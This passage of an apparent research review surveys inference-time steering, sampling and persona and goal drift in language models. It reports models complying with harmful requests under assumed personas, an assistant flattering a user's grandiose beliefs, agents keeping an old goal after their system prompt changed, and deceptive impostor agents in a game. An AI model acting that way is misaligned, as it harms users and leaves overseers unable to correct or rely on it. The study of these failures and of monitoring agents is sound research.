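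πᵢ(first i tokens) / πᵢ₋₁(first i − 1 tokens).

In general, this ratio is not an ordinary next-token probability, because the two policies are not the same distribution seen at two lengths. In the example with two openings, suppose the partial scores are the average rewards, 2 and 2.5. The ideal policy for one-token answers then opens with "a" 38% of the time, while the ideal policy for two-token answers, which uses the final rewards, opens with "a" 70% of the time.

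Soft values are the scores that make the policies agree at every length, but calculating them exactly means summing over all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations. Rashid and colleagues therefore accept the inconsistency as a necessary trade-off, and argue that no prefix length is better than another for defining the right policy. But the policy for full length seems preferable, because people compared complete answers when they supplied the preferences, and users read complete answers.

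Training on partial answers still helped. When GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, summarised Reddit posts, guidance by a reward model trained this way earned an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for guidance by an ordinary reward model and 2.41 for fine-tuning with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The standard errors were about 0.2. Best-of-10, which scores only finished answers and so avoids having to judge partial ones, earned 2.2 on the summaries but did much better than token-by-token guidance on dialogue (0.17 compared with −0.88) and on general instructions (1.15 compared with 0.21). Best-of-10 has to generate nine extra answers, whereas guiding Llama-2-7B in the dialogue test added less than half the work of generating one.

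### Low temperature and whole-answer sharpening

The same gap between local and global choices appears without any reward model. Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to a power α, while power sampling raises the probability of each whole answer to α. Karan and Du prove that the two methods are not equivalent, although people often assume they are.

The following example adapts one of theirs. There are three possible two-token answers, and α is 2.

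| Distribution | ab | ba | bb | Opens with a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Low temperature | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Power sampling | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Low temperature squares the probabilities of the two openings, 0.44 for a and 0.56 for b, and so favours b. Opening b is more likely only because it leads to two answers, each with a probability of 0.28. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the three answers before adding them up for each opening, so a gets 0.44² = 0.194 and b gets 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157. Low temperature makes ab less likely than it was, even though ab is the most likely single answer.

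Ji and colleagues, in their work on faster power sampling, give the missing factor. The right weight for a token is its low-temperature weight times

ζ = Σ π₀(completion)^α, with the sum over all completions after that token.

In the example, ζ is 1 after a, which has one certain completion, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. Multiplying b's low-temperature weight of 0.314 by 0.5 gives 0.157, its weight under power sampling. On the last token, low temperature and power sampling are the same because nothing is left to complete. On earlier tokens, ζ acts as a soft value, and the program has to estimate it by sampling continuations. Including it seems worthwhile, since power sampling beat low temperature in 11 of the 12 benchmark comparisons that Karan and Du ran.

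Activation steering at a model's last layer is also a local rule, because it applies a fixed factor to each token regardless of what that token leads to. Even if the developer wanted exactly the words that the vector favours, the steered model would not produce whole answers in the proportions implied by a reward for those words.

### Small errors in long answers

The implied reward has one bracketed term for each partial answer, and these terms add up over the length of the answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows how much damage this can do. In its example, a reference model writes a, b and c with equal probability, and the target allows any string without a c. The value function is almost perfect, but it overestimates exp(V/β) by a factor of 1 + ε for every partial answer that ends in a.

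With ε = 0.1, the program writes "a" 52.4% of the time instead of the intended 50%. Over 100 tokens, this is hard to notice. Over 10,000 tokens, the program averages about 5,240 "a"s instead of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the actual and intended distributions hardly overlap. The output still contains no "c", so a developer who checked only that rule would find nothing wrong.

Timing errors can be worse. If the value function responds to each token one step late, it gives every candidate for the next token the same score, so the program writes exactly as the unguided model would, even though the value function contains useful information about every token already written.

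Errors don't build up in this way if the value function is consistent, meaning that it gives the exact soft values for some reward, even a wrong one. Every bracket is then zero, and the program coherently optimises for a slightly wrong reward. Some methods learn value functions in a form that guarantees consistency, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives this as the reason they seem to work better for choosing single tokens. Training a network to predict values by ordinary regression doesn't guarantee consistency.

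Steering also produces text for which value functions have had little training data. Developers often train these functions on the reference model's own answers, but a well-steered program soon reaches partial answers that the reference model seldom writes. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) therefore retrains the value function on steered outputs and repeats the process. Zhou and colleagues start each training answer with the steered policy and let the reference model finish it. This matches the definition of the soft value, which is based on the reference model's completions of the text so far.

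Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, measured the effect of letting poor value estimates influence every token. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 everyday requests and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The unsteered model scored 1.81. Steering with an ordinary reward model lowered the score to −9.57, while steering with their own trained value function raised it to 4.47. The best results came from steering only 20% to 80% of the tokens, chosen where the model was unsure what to write next. Under the exact rule, leaving tokens unsteered could only move the output away from the target. The improvement from steering fewer tokens therefore suggests that the value function, the reward model behind it, or both were inaccurate.

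### Correcting course with many drafts

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo reduces the harm from bad value estimates by writing many drafts at once. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models. It belongs to the same family as the method of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, but the weights on its drafts come from "twists", learned estimates of how well each partial answer will turn out. The ideal twist is proportional to exp(V/β).

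In the simplest version, the program does the following.

1. It extends each of K drafts by one token from the reference model.
2. It weights each draft by its new twist divided by its old one. With ideal twists, this is the factor from the exact rule.
3. It redraws K drafts in proportion to these weights.
4. At the last token, it uses the true exp(r/β) in place of the twist.

The last step corrects earlier mistakes. The example with two openings shows this, using 1,000 drafts and twists wrongly based on average rewards. After one token and a redraw, about 378 drafts open with a and 622 with b. The reference model then completes the drafts that open with a, giving 189 worth 4 points and 189 worth nothing. Each draft's final weight is exp(r) divided by its old twist. This weight is e⁴/e² = 7.39 for the 4-point drafts, 0.14 for the 0-point drafts and 1 for those that open with b. An answer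 drawn in proportion to these weights has a 70% chance of opening with a, as the target requires.

With K = 1, reweighting has no effect because there is only one draft to choose. As K grows, the output approaches the target even with poor twists, but worse twists require more drafts. Writing K drafts takes roughly K times as much generation as writing one, and the twists must also be trained. Zhao and colleagues also use the twists, in place of the plain reference model, to propose tokens, which can reduce the K needed. A promising opening that the program drops early is still lost unless the reference model happens to write it again.

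*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proposes a program that, at each step, either extends the answer or removes its last token, with probabilities that depend on the value estimates. If the final reward is exact and the value estimates are off by no more than some fixed factor, the program's finished answers approach the target distribution however long they are. Backtracking also lets the program use value estimates that arrive a step late, because it can still remove a token whose value turns out to be low. However, the running time grows with at least the square of the answer's length.

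### Look-ahead in a trained model

Blondel and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as distilling a target distribution over whole answers into a next-token policy. The trained model therefore doesn't calculate soft values as it writes. If training succeeds completely, the probability of each opening already reflects what the model will write afterwards. They also show that a model can plan ahead while predicting one token at a time, provided it can represent any function of the text so far.

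A particular training run may not get there. In the two-opening example, training starts from the reference model, which follows opening a with the 4-point ending only half the time. Opening a therefore earns 2 points on average and b earns 2.5, so the first updates wrongly push the model towards b, as average-reward guidance does. The updates start to favour a only once the model follows it with the 4-point ending about 64% of the time. If the model has almost stopped writing a by then, it gets little practice at choosing the ending and may take a long time to recover. If the run ends early, the mistaken preference for b can remain in the weights.

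Zhou and colleagues found a case in which a model never learned to look ahead from ordinary next-token training. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, with several paths leading out from the centre, and has to write out the path to a given end point. Only the first step involves a choice, because after that there is only one way to go. The model learns a shortcut, picking a first step at random and following that path to its end. With five paths, this works 20% of the time.

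Fine-tuning with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, or with RPO, which trains on preferences, did no better than the shortcut. DPO, a method related to RPO, reduced accuracy to zero. Steering the same kind of model with a learned value function brought accuracy close to 100%, whether the function predicted soft values or average rewards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is hard to unlearn. The experiment shows that, at least on a synthetic puzzle, judging a first step can be easier to learn than choosing one. It doesn't show that search is better than learning in general, because the value function was itself a trained network.

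Fine-tuning on examples has a different weakness, because the model only continues good answers during training and is never trained on its own mistakes. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that such a model does not learn to handle errors that compound as it writes. Reinforcement learning does train the model on its own text, but they find that training on correctness alone makes its probabilities less reliable.

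Errors accumulate in both trained and steered models. The divergence D(π‖π*) for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers the model writes. A model that diverges by 0.001 per token therefore diverges by 1 over a thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning penalises the whole sum because it scores complete answers, whereas a value function trained by regression may look accurate at every position while its errors add up.

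Zhao and colleagues can check how well training has worked by estimating a trained model's divergence from the target in both directions, given at least one exact sample from the target. Both directions matter because PPO minimises only D(π‖π*). In the example, a model that never opened with b but was otherwise perfect would have a D(π‖π*) of only 0.36 but an infinite D(π*‖π).

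## Coherence over long conversations and tasks

A user who asks for a route from Leeds to Lisbon may then ask about hotels, visas and a change of dates. The twentieth reply should be consistent with the first, and if the developer made the assistant cautious, it should still be cautious. Choosing every token correctly within each reply doesn't guarantee this, as in the earlier example of the house move.

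### How earlier replies affect later ones

A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so its only record of what has happened is the context, the text it processes before writing the next reply. Each reply is added to the context, and models tend to continue the patterns there, so steered text can make a behaviour persist. If a steering vector made ten replies cheerful, the eleventh will probably be cheerful too, even if the operator has just switched the vector off. Most programs that run models also store intermediate results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and results computed under steering still influence later tokens.

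This can turn a well-chosen push into an excessive one. As a simple model, let xₖ be how strongly reply k shows the behaviour, c the fraction that carries over from the reply before, and p the push that a fixed vector adds each time:

xₖ = c · xₖ₋₁ + p.

If x₀ is zero, the first reply has strength p and later replies approach p/(1 − c). With c = 0.5 the behaviour ends up twice as strong as in the first reply, and with c = 0.8 five times as strong. A developer who set the strength by testing single replies would therefore set it too high. If the program instead measured the behaviour and added only what was missing, the strength would stay at its target. Real conversations are more complicated, but experiments show a similar difference between adding a fixed amount and correcting by a measured amount.

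A system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, tends to lose influence as the conversation goes on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself, a change researchers call persona drift. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model giving the system prompt less weight as more text accumulates.

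### Where the trained assistant sits

Training gives a chat model a default character, the helpful assistant, which it adopts without a system prompt. To find out how firmly models keep to this character, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) first located it in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They had each model play 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts. For every role, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which made 1,200 answers. A judge model removed answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest. They also recorded the model answering the same questions as itself. The Assistant Axis is then

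v = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the role vectors).

This is the usual way to make a steering vector, with all the other roles together serving as the opposite of the assistant. The resulting vector closely matched the main direction along which the roles differed. Evaluators and consultants were at one end of that direction and bards and ghosts at the other, with the default assistant close to one end. The roles fell in nearly the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

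The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues added v to versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pretrained, the models more often described themselves in supportive professional roles, such as therapist or consultant. Later training apparently built the assistant from human characters the models had already learned to imitate.

### When the trained assistant drifts

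Lu and colleagues then measured where each reply lay along the axis as a conversation went on. Other language models played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The assistants drifted only slightly when helping with code or writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three assistant models, whichever of three other models played the user.

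The character seems to depend mainly on the current subject, rather than drifting as small errors add up. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. However, each message also depends on the conversation before it.

Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its replies moved away from the assistant's usual range. A series of ordinary requests for explanations brought them back. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the runs.

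A model that leaves the assistant's range doesn't always become harmful. Angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52), and models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

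### Activation capping

To hold a model near its trained character, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which edits the activations h only when their projection on the axis, ⟨h, v⟩, falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Suppose v has length one and the threshold τ is 5. A token with a projection of 7 stays as it is, because the minimum is zero. For a token with a projection of 3, the minimum is −2, so the program adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. The program repeats this at every token, in 8 neighbouring layers of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. The best threshold was close to the assistant's own average, so the program probably also makes small edits to many ordinary replies.

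The main test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to these prompts 65% to 89% of the time. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised the scores slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. A 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35% of the answers harmful.

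These are short exchanges, and the evidence for long conversations comes from a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping switched on. In one, Qwen had originally told a user with grandiose theories about AI consciousness that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In the conversation with a distressed user that Lambert recounts, the capped Llama suggested contact with other people and recognised signs of a crisis that the uncapped model had missed. But a real user would have answered the capped model differently, so a replay can't show where the conversation would have gone.

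In these cases, an inference-time method made a trained behaviour more stable. The method keeps activations in the region where training usually puts them and adds no character of its own, so it would presumably preserve any bad habits the assistant has in that region. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character, which makes it hard to use trained behaviour as a stable standard for judging steering.

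### Steering for twenty turns

Most steering experiments stop after one reply. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of 20 replies in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They steered Qwen3-8B towards each of five concepts, such as islands or textures, in six conversations per concept. The follow-up questions were the same for every method and made sense only given the earlier replies. They chose each method's settings on the first turn and kept them for the rest of the conversation.

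A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how clearly it contained the concept and how fluent it was. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
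| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Mean difference | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

With the mean-difference vector, the model kept producing the concept as often as before, but the writing around it degenerated into repetition. Replies stayed perfectly fluent under the system prompt, but the concept faded from them. Under Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts activations at several layers instead of adding one fixed vector, both the concept's presence and the fluency declined somewhat.

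The method that Xenos and colleagues developed still adds one vector at one layer, but it filters that vector first. The program subtracts the average of all concepts from the average of the target concept. It then keeps only the part of this difference that lies along directions where the target's activations vary more than those of other concepts:

v = P(μ_target − μ_all),

where P is the filter. This removes accidental features of the examples, such as a shared topic. In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of their examples from a single topic. The steering score of an unfiltered vector fell by 46%, while that of the filtered one fell by 12%. An accidental feature may do little harm in one reply, but a program that adds it to every token for 20 turns gives it many chances to spread through the context.

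Even the filtered vector lost 15 points of fluency, and nobody knows whether the decline would have levelled off. It finished ahead of the system prompt by about eight replies out of 90. The judge stopped rating relevance after the first turn, so a fluent reply about islands that ignored the question would have counted as a success. The researchers chose the mean-difference vector's strength for single replies, so it might have lasted longer at a lower strength.

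### Corrections that depend on the token

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a measured correction lasts better than a fixed push. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it either to conceal its mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion.

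One method added the same vector to every token. The other two acted only on tokens whose projection ρ on the steering direction fell below a boundary m between good and bad behaviour. Of these, the target method moved each such token to a set value typical of good behaviour. The mirror method reflected it across the boundary:

h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)v, if ρ < m.

With m = 4 and α = 1, a token at 1 moves to 7, a token at 3.9 moves to 4.1, and a token at 5 does not move.

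The researchers ran 20 five-turn conversations for honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations for compassion, with an unsteered copy of the model playing the user. All three methods restored the desired behaviour and sustained it, but the quality of the writing differed. Under the fixed vector, coherence declined over the ten turns of the compassion conversations, and the model reused the most sentences and phrases from earlier replies. Some repetition builds up in any long conversation, and the mirror method added the least. In the honesty conversations, the model steered with the mirror method repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model with an honest system prompt.

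Steering only the activations that fall below a boundary helps if the boundary is in the right place. For honesty in Llama, the activations for neutral text, such as exam questions, lay near or below the boundary. The target method therefore edited activations for text unrelated to honesty, and the model's general abilities declined.

Neither group tested best-of-n or token-by-token reward guidance over many turns. Best-of-n doesn't change the activations, so it shouldn't cause the same repetition loops. But the replies it picks still become part of the context. It can keep a plan consistent only if the reward model scores each reply together with the rest of the conversation.

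### When a steered model restarts

Models can also resist steering within a single answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday things while steering them towards unrelated topics. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into many features, each often tied to one recognisable topic. They set the steering strengths so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100.

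When Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while a steering vector was active, it began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the vector was still active. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. The other four models, all smaller, did so less than 1% of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering.

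Off-topic text in the context is enough to prompt a model to correct itself, so a steered model's self-corrections don't show that it detects the interference in its own activations. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the opening of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, against about half of the steered model's. Steering therefore makes self-correction both rarer and less effective.

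Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of the text in 447 corrected answers while steering continued. A steered continuation scored 8.7 with no helpful text before it and 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage as long as the correction. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

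Some internal features contribute to successful restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero cut the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features instead gave a rate of 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original. On new questions, zeroing the 26 features cut the rate by 30% to 45%. These features are a mixed group, and most successful restarts still occurred without them, so they are at most part of the mechanism.

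The 3.8% rate may understate resistance, because the judge counted only explicit restarts and missed answers that drifted back to the question without comment. It applies to single answers under strong, irrelevant steering. If every reply in a 20-turn conversation had an independent 3.8% chance of a successful restart, 54% of conversations would contain at least one, but nobody has measured this.

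### Do trained and steered aims conflict?

Llama's restarts show a trained tendency to answer the question working against a vector that steers the model away from it. The resulting text is incoherent because it follows one influence and then the other. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same resistance could weaken steering that a developer adds for safety, since the model can't distinguish a helpful vector from a harmful one. They haven't yet tested vectors for honesty or harmful behaviour.

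Herbster and colleagues used steering to counter an unwelcome tendency that a model had learned in training, and largely succeeded. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had lowered a Llama model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. An honesty vector taken from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. The vector therefore still worked after fine-tuning had changed the model's weights.

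They also tried honesty steering in a text version of Among Us, a game in which impostors win by deceiving their crewmates. When they steered only the impostors, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The honest behaviour lasted through many moves, even though lying was useful. It is less clear whether the impostors had a steady aim, because their instructions still told them to win, and an impostor that tries to win while giving itself away has two conflicting aims. The win rate doesn't show whether the vector replaced the aim of winning or only stopped the impostors from lying to achieve it.

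### Goals in long tasks

An agent is a model that takes actions with tools over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, the tendency of an agent to move away from its original goal. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund and were told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they held. The agents then received news stories and emails that put pressure on them to pursue the other goal but contained no order to change.

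The drift score compared the share of money invested in suitable stocks with the share in a run without pressure. With simple instructions to maximise profits, the four models scored from 0.51 to 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. More forceful instructions reduced drift in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift rose with the models' tendency to repeat patterns, which increased as the context grew.

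Later models did much better in the same simulation, but they could pick up drift from the context. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any of the 2025 models they tested. They then let GPT-4o mini, an older model that did drift, run the fund for 30 steps before another model took over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across settings. How well a model obeyed the system prompt over a conflicting user message was a poor predictor of this resistance, since Qwen3-235B was among the better models at obeying the system prompt but resisted inherited drift poorly.

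A model's own earlier actions can also keep it from following a new system prompt. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal.

In another test, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 32 steps, then for 10 more after it should have switched to profit. Most of the models that took over put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the stocks already held. They could usually identify the right goal, but they acted on both goals at once, which is a failure of coherence.

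These goals came from prompts, and neither group steered activations or trained a goal into the weights. But the results suggest that an operator can't always end a steered behaviour mid-task by switching off the vector. Dozens of earlier actions would remain in the context, and a susceptible model might keep acting the same way.

### A second model that watches for drift

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" in a different sense. A second language model, the steering agent, follows the first one's work and intervenes when it goes off course. In one example, a search agent found the name of the actress it needed on its first search, then wasted three more searches on the same film.

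After each step, the steering agent compares its probabilities for "yes" and "no" to estimate whether intervening would change the outcome. This takes very little computation. If the estimate is high enough, the agent reasons at length and writes an intervention. Shen and colleagues trained the steering agent by reinforcement learning and never changed the working agent's weights. From the same point in a task, they tried several interventions and also let the work continue undisturbed, then rewarded interventions that led to better final answers.

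The working agent was Qwen2.5-7B, and the steering agent was the stronger Qwen3-8B. Over seven sets of search questions, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, rose from 42.70 to 49.36 with slightly less than one intervention per task. Without the special training, steering raised the score only to 44.54. Training Qwen3-8B to plan the task in advance or check the result afterwards gave scores of about 45.9 and 44.9 respectively. Help from a stronger model therefore explains only part of the gain, and the timing seems to matter too.

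The trained steering agent also worked with models it had never supervised, and raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 33.14 to 48.92. In a team of five agents, it raised the score by 5.34 points. An untrained steering agent that intervened at every handoff lowered the team's score by 7.14 points and raised the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1.

F1 measures final answers, so it gives only indirect evidence about drift. The gain in the single-agent tests reached 17.11 points with the most frequent interventions, but at that frequency the steering agent may have been doing much of the task itself. Like the safety-trained anchor model that Chawla and colleagues pair with a specialist, the steering agent supplies trained behaviour from outside the system it guides. It also resembles capping, because it compares the current state with a standard and acts only when intervention seems necessary.

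### Training and steering side by side

The study that comes closest to directly comparing trained and steered character uses short exchanges. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 personas, including a sarcastic one and a loving one, through training, steering and system prompts. For the training, they taught each model to prefer answers that a larger model had written in character, then trained it further on its own descriptions of itself and on conversations in which it played both sides.

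A judge model rated the trained answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, 94% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 82% for Gemma 3 4B. Steered answers were often exaggerated. For example, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic answered a question about vaccines with a stream of capital letters and hyphenated words. Trained behaviour also held up best on average when users told the models to drop the persona, though steering was much more robust than a system prompt on Llama and Gemma.

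Maiya and colleagues found the steering strength hard to tune, so some of the lost coherence may come from steering too strongly. Their only test with an earlier reply in the context had two turns and didn't include steering. The original model answered first, and a trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more" in character. A classifier that identified personas scored the fully trained models at 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that weren't also trained on their own writing. More training on a character apparently helps a model maintain it after an earlier reply that was out of character.

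*Point of Order* (2025) covers long simulations of people taking part in civic deliberation, but it compares fine-tuning with prompting. It measures how reliably a classifier can tell which speaker a turn belongs to, and how much this changes between the early and late parts of a simulation. Fine-tuning reduced the average change from 0.128 to 0.080, though it did better in only 12 of 18 matched comparisons. Fine-tuned characters often became *more* recognisable over time. *Point of Order* suggests that this is because a growing transcript looks increasingly like the training transcripts. If so, the context was reinforcing the trained behaviour.

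No published study appears to compare trained and steered aims of matched strength over a long task. Xenos and colleagues ran long conversations but had no trained model for comparison, and Maiya and colleagues did not test their trained models in long conversations. A fair experiment would train one copy of a model and steer another until their first replies were equally fluent and showed the behaviour equally strongly. It would then give both the same task and measure the behaviour, fluency and progress on the task at every step. Switching off the steering vector halfway through some runs would show how much of the steered behaviour the context could sustain without it.
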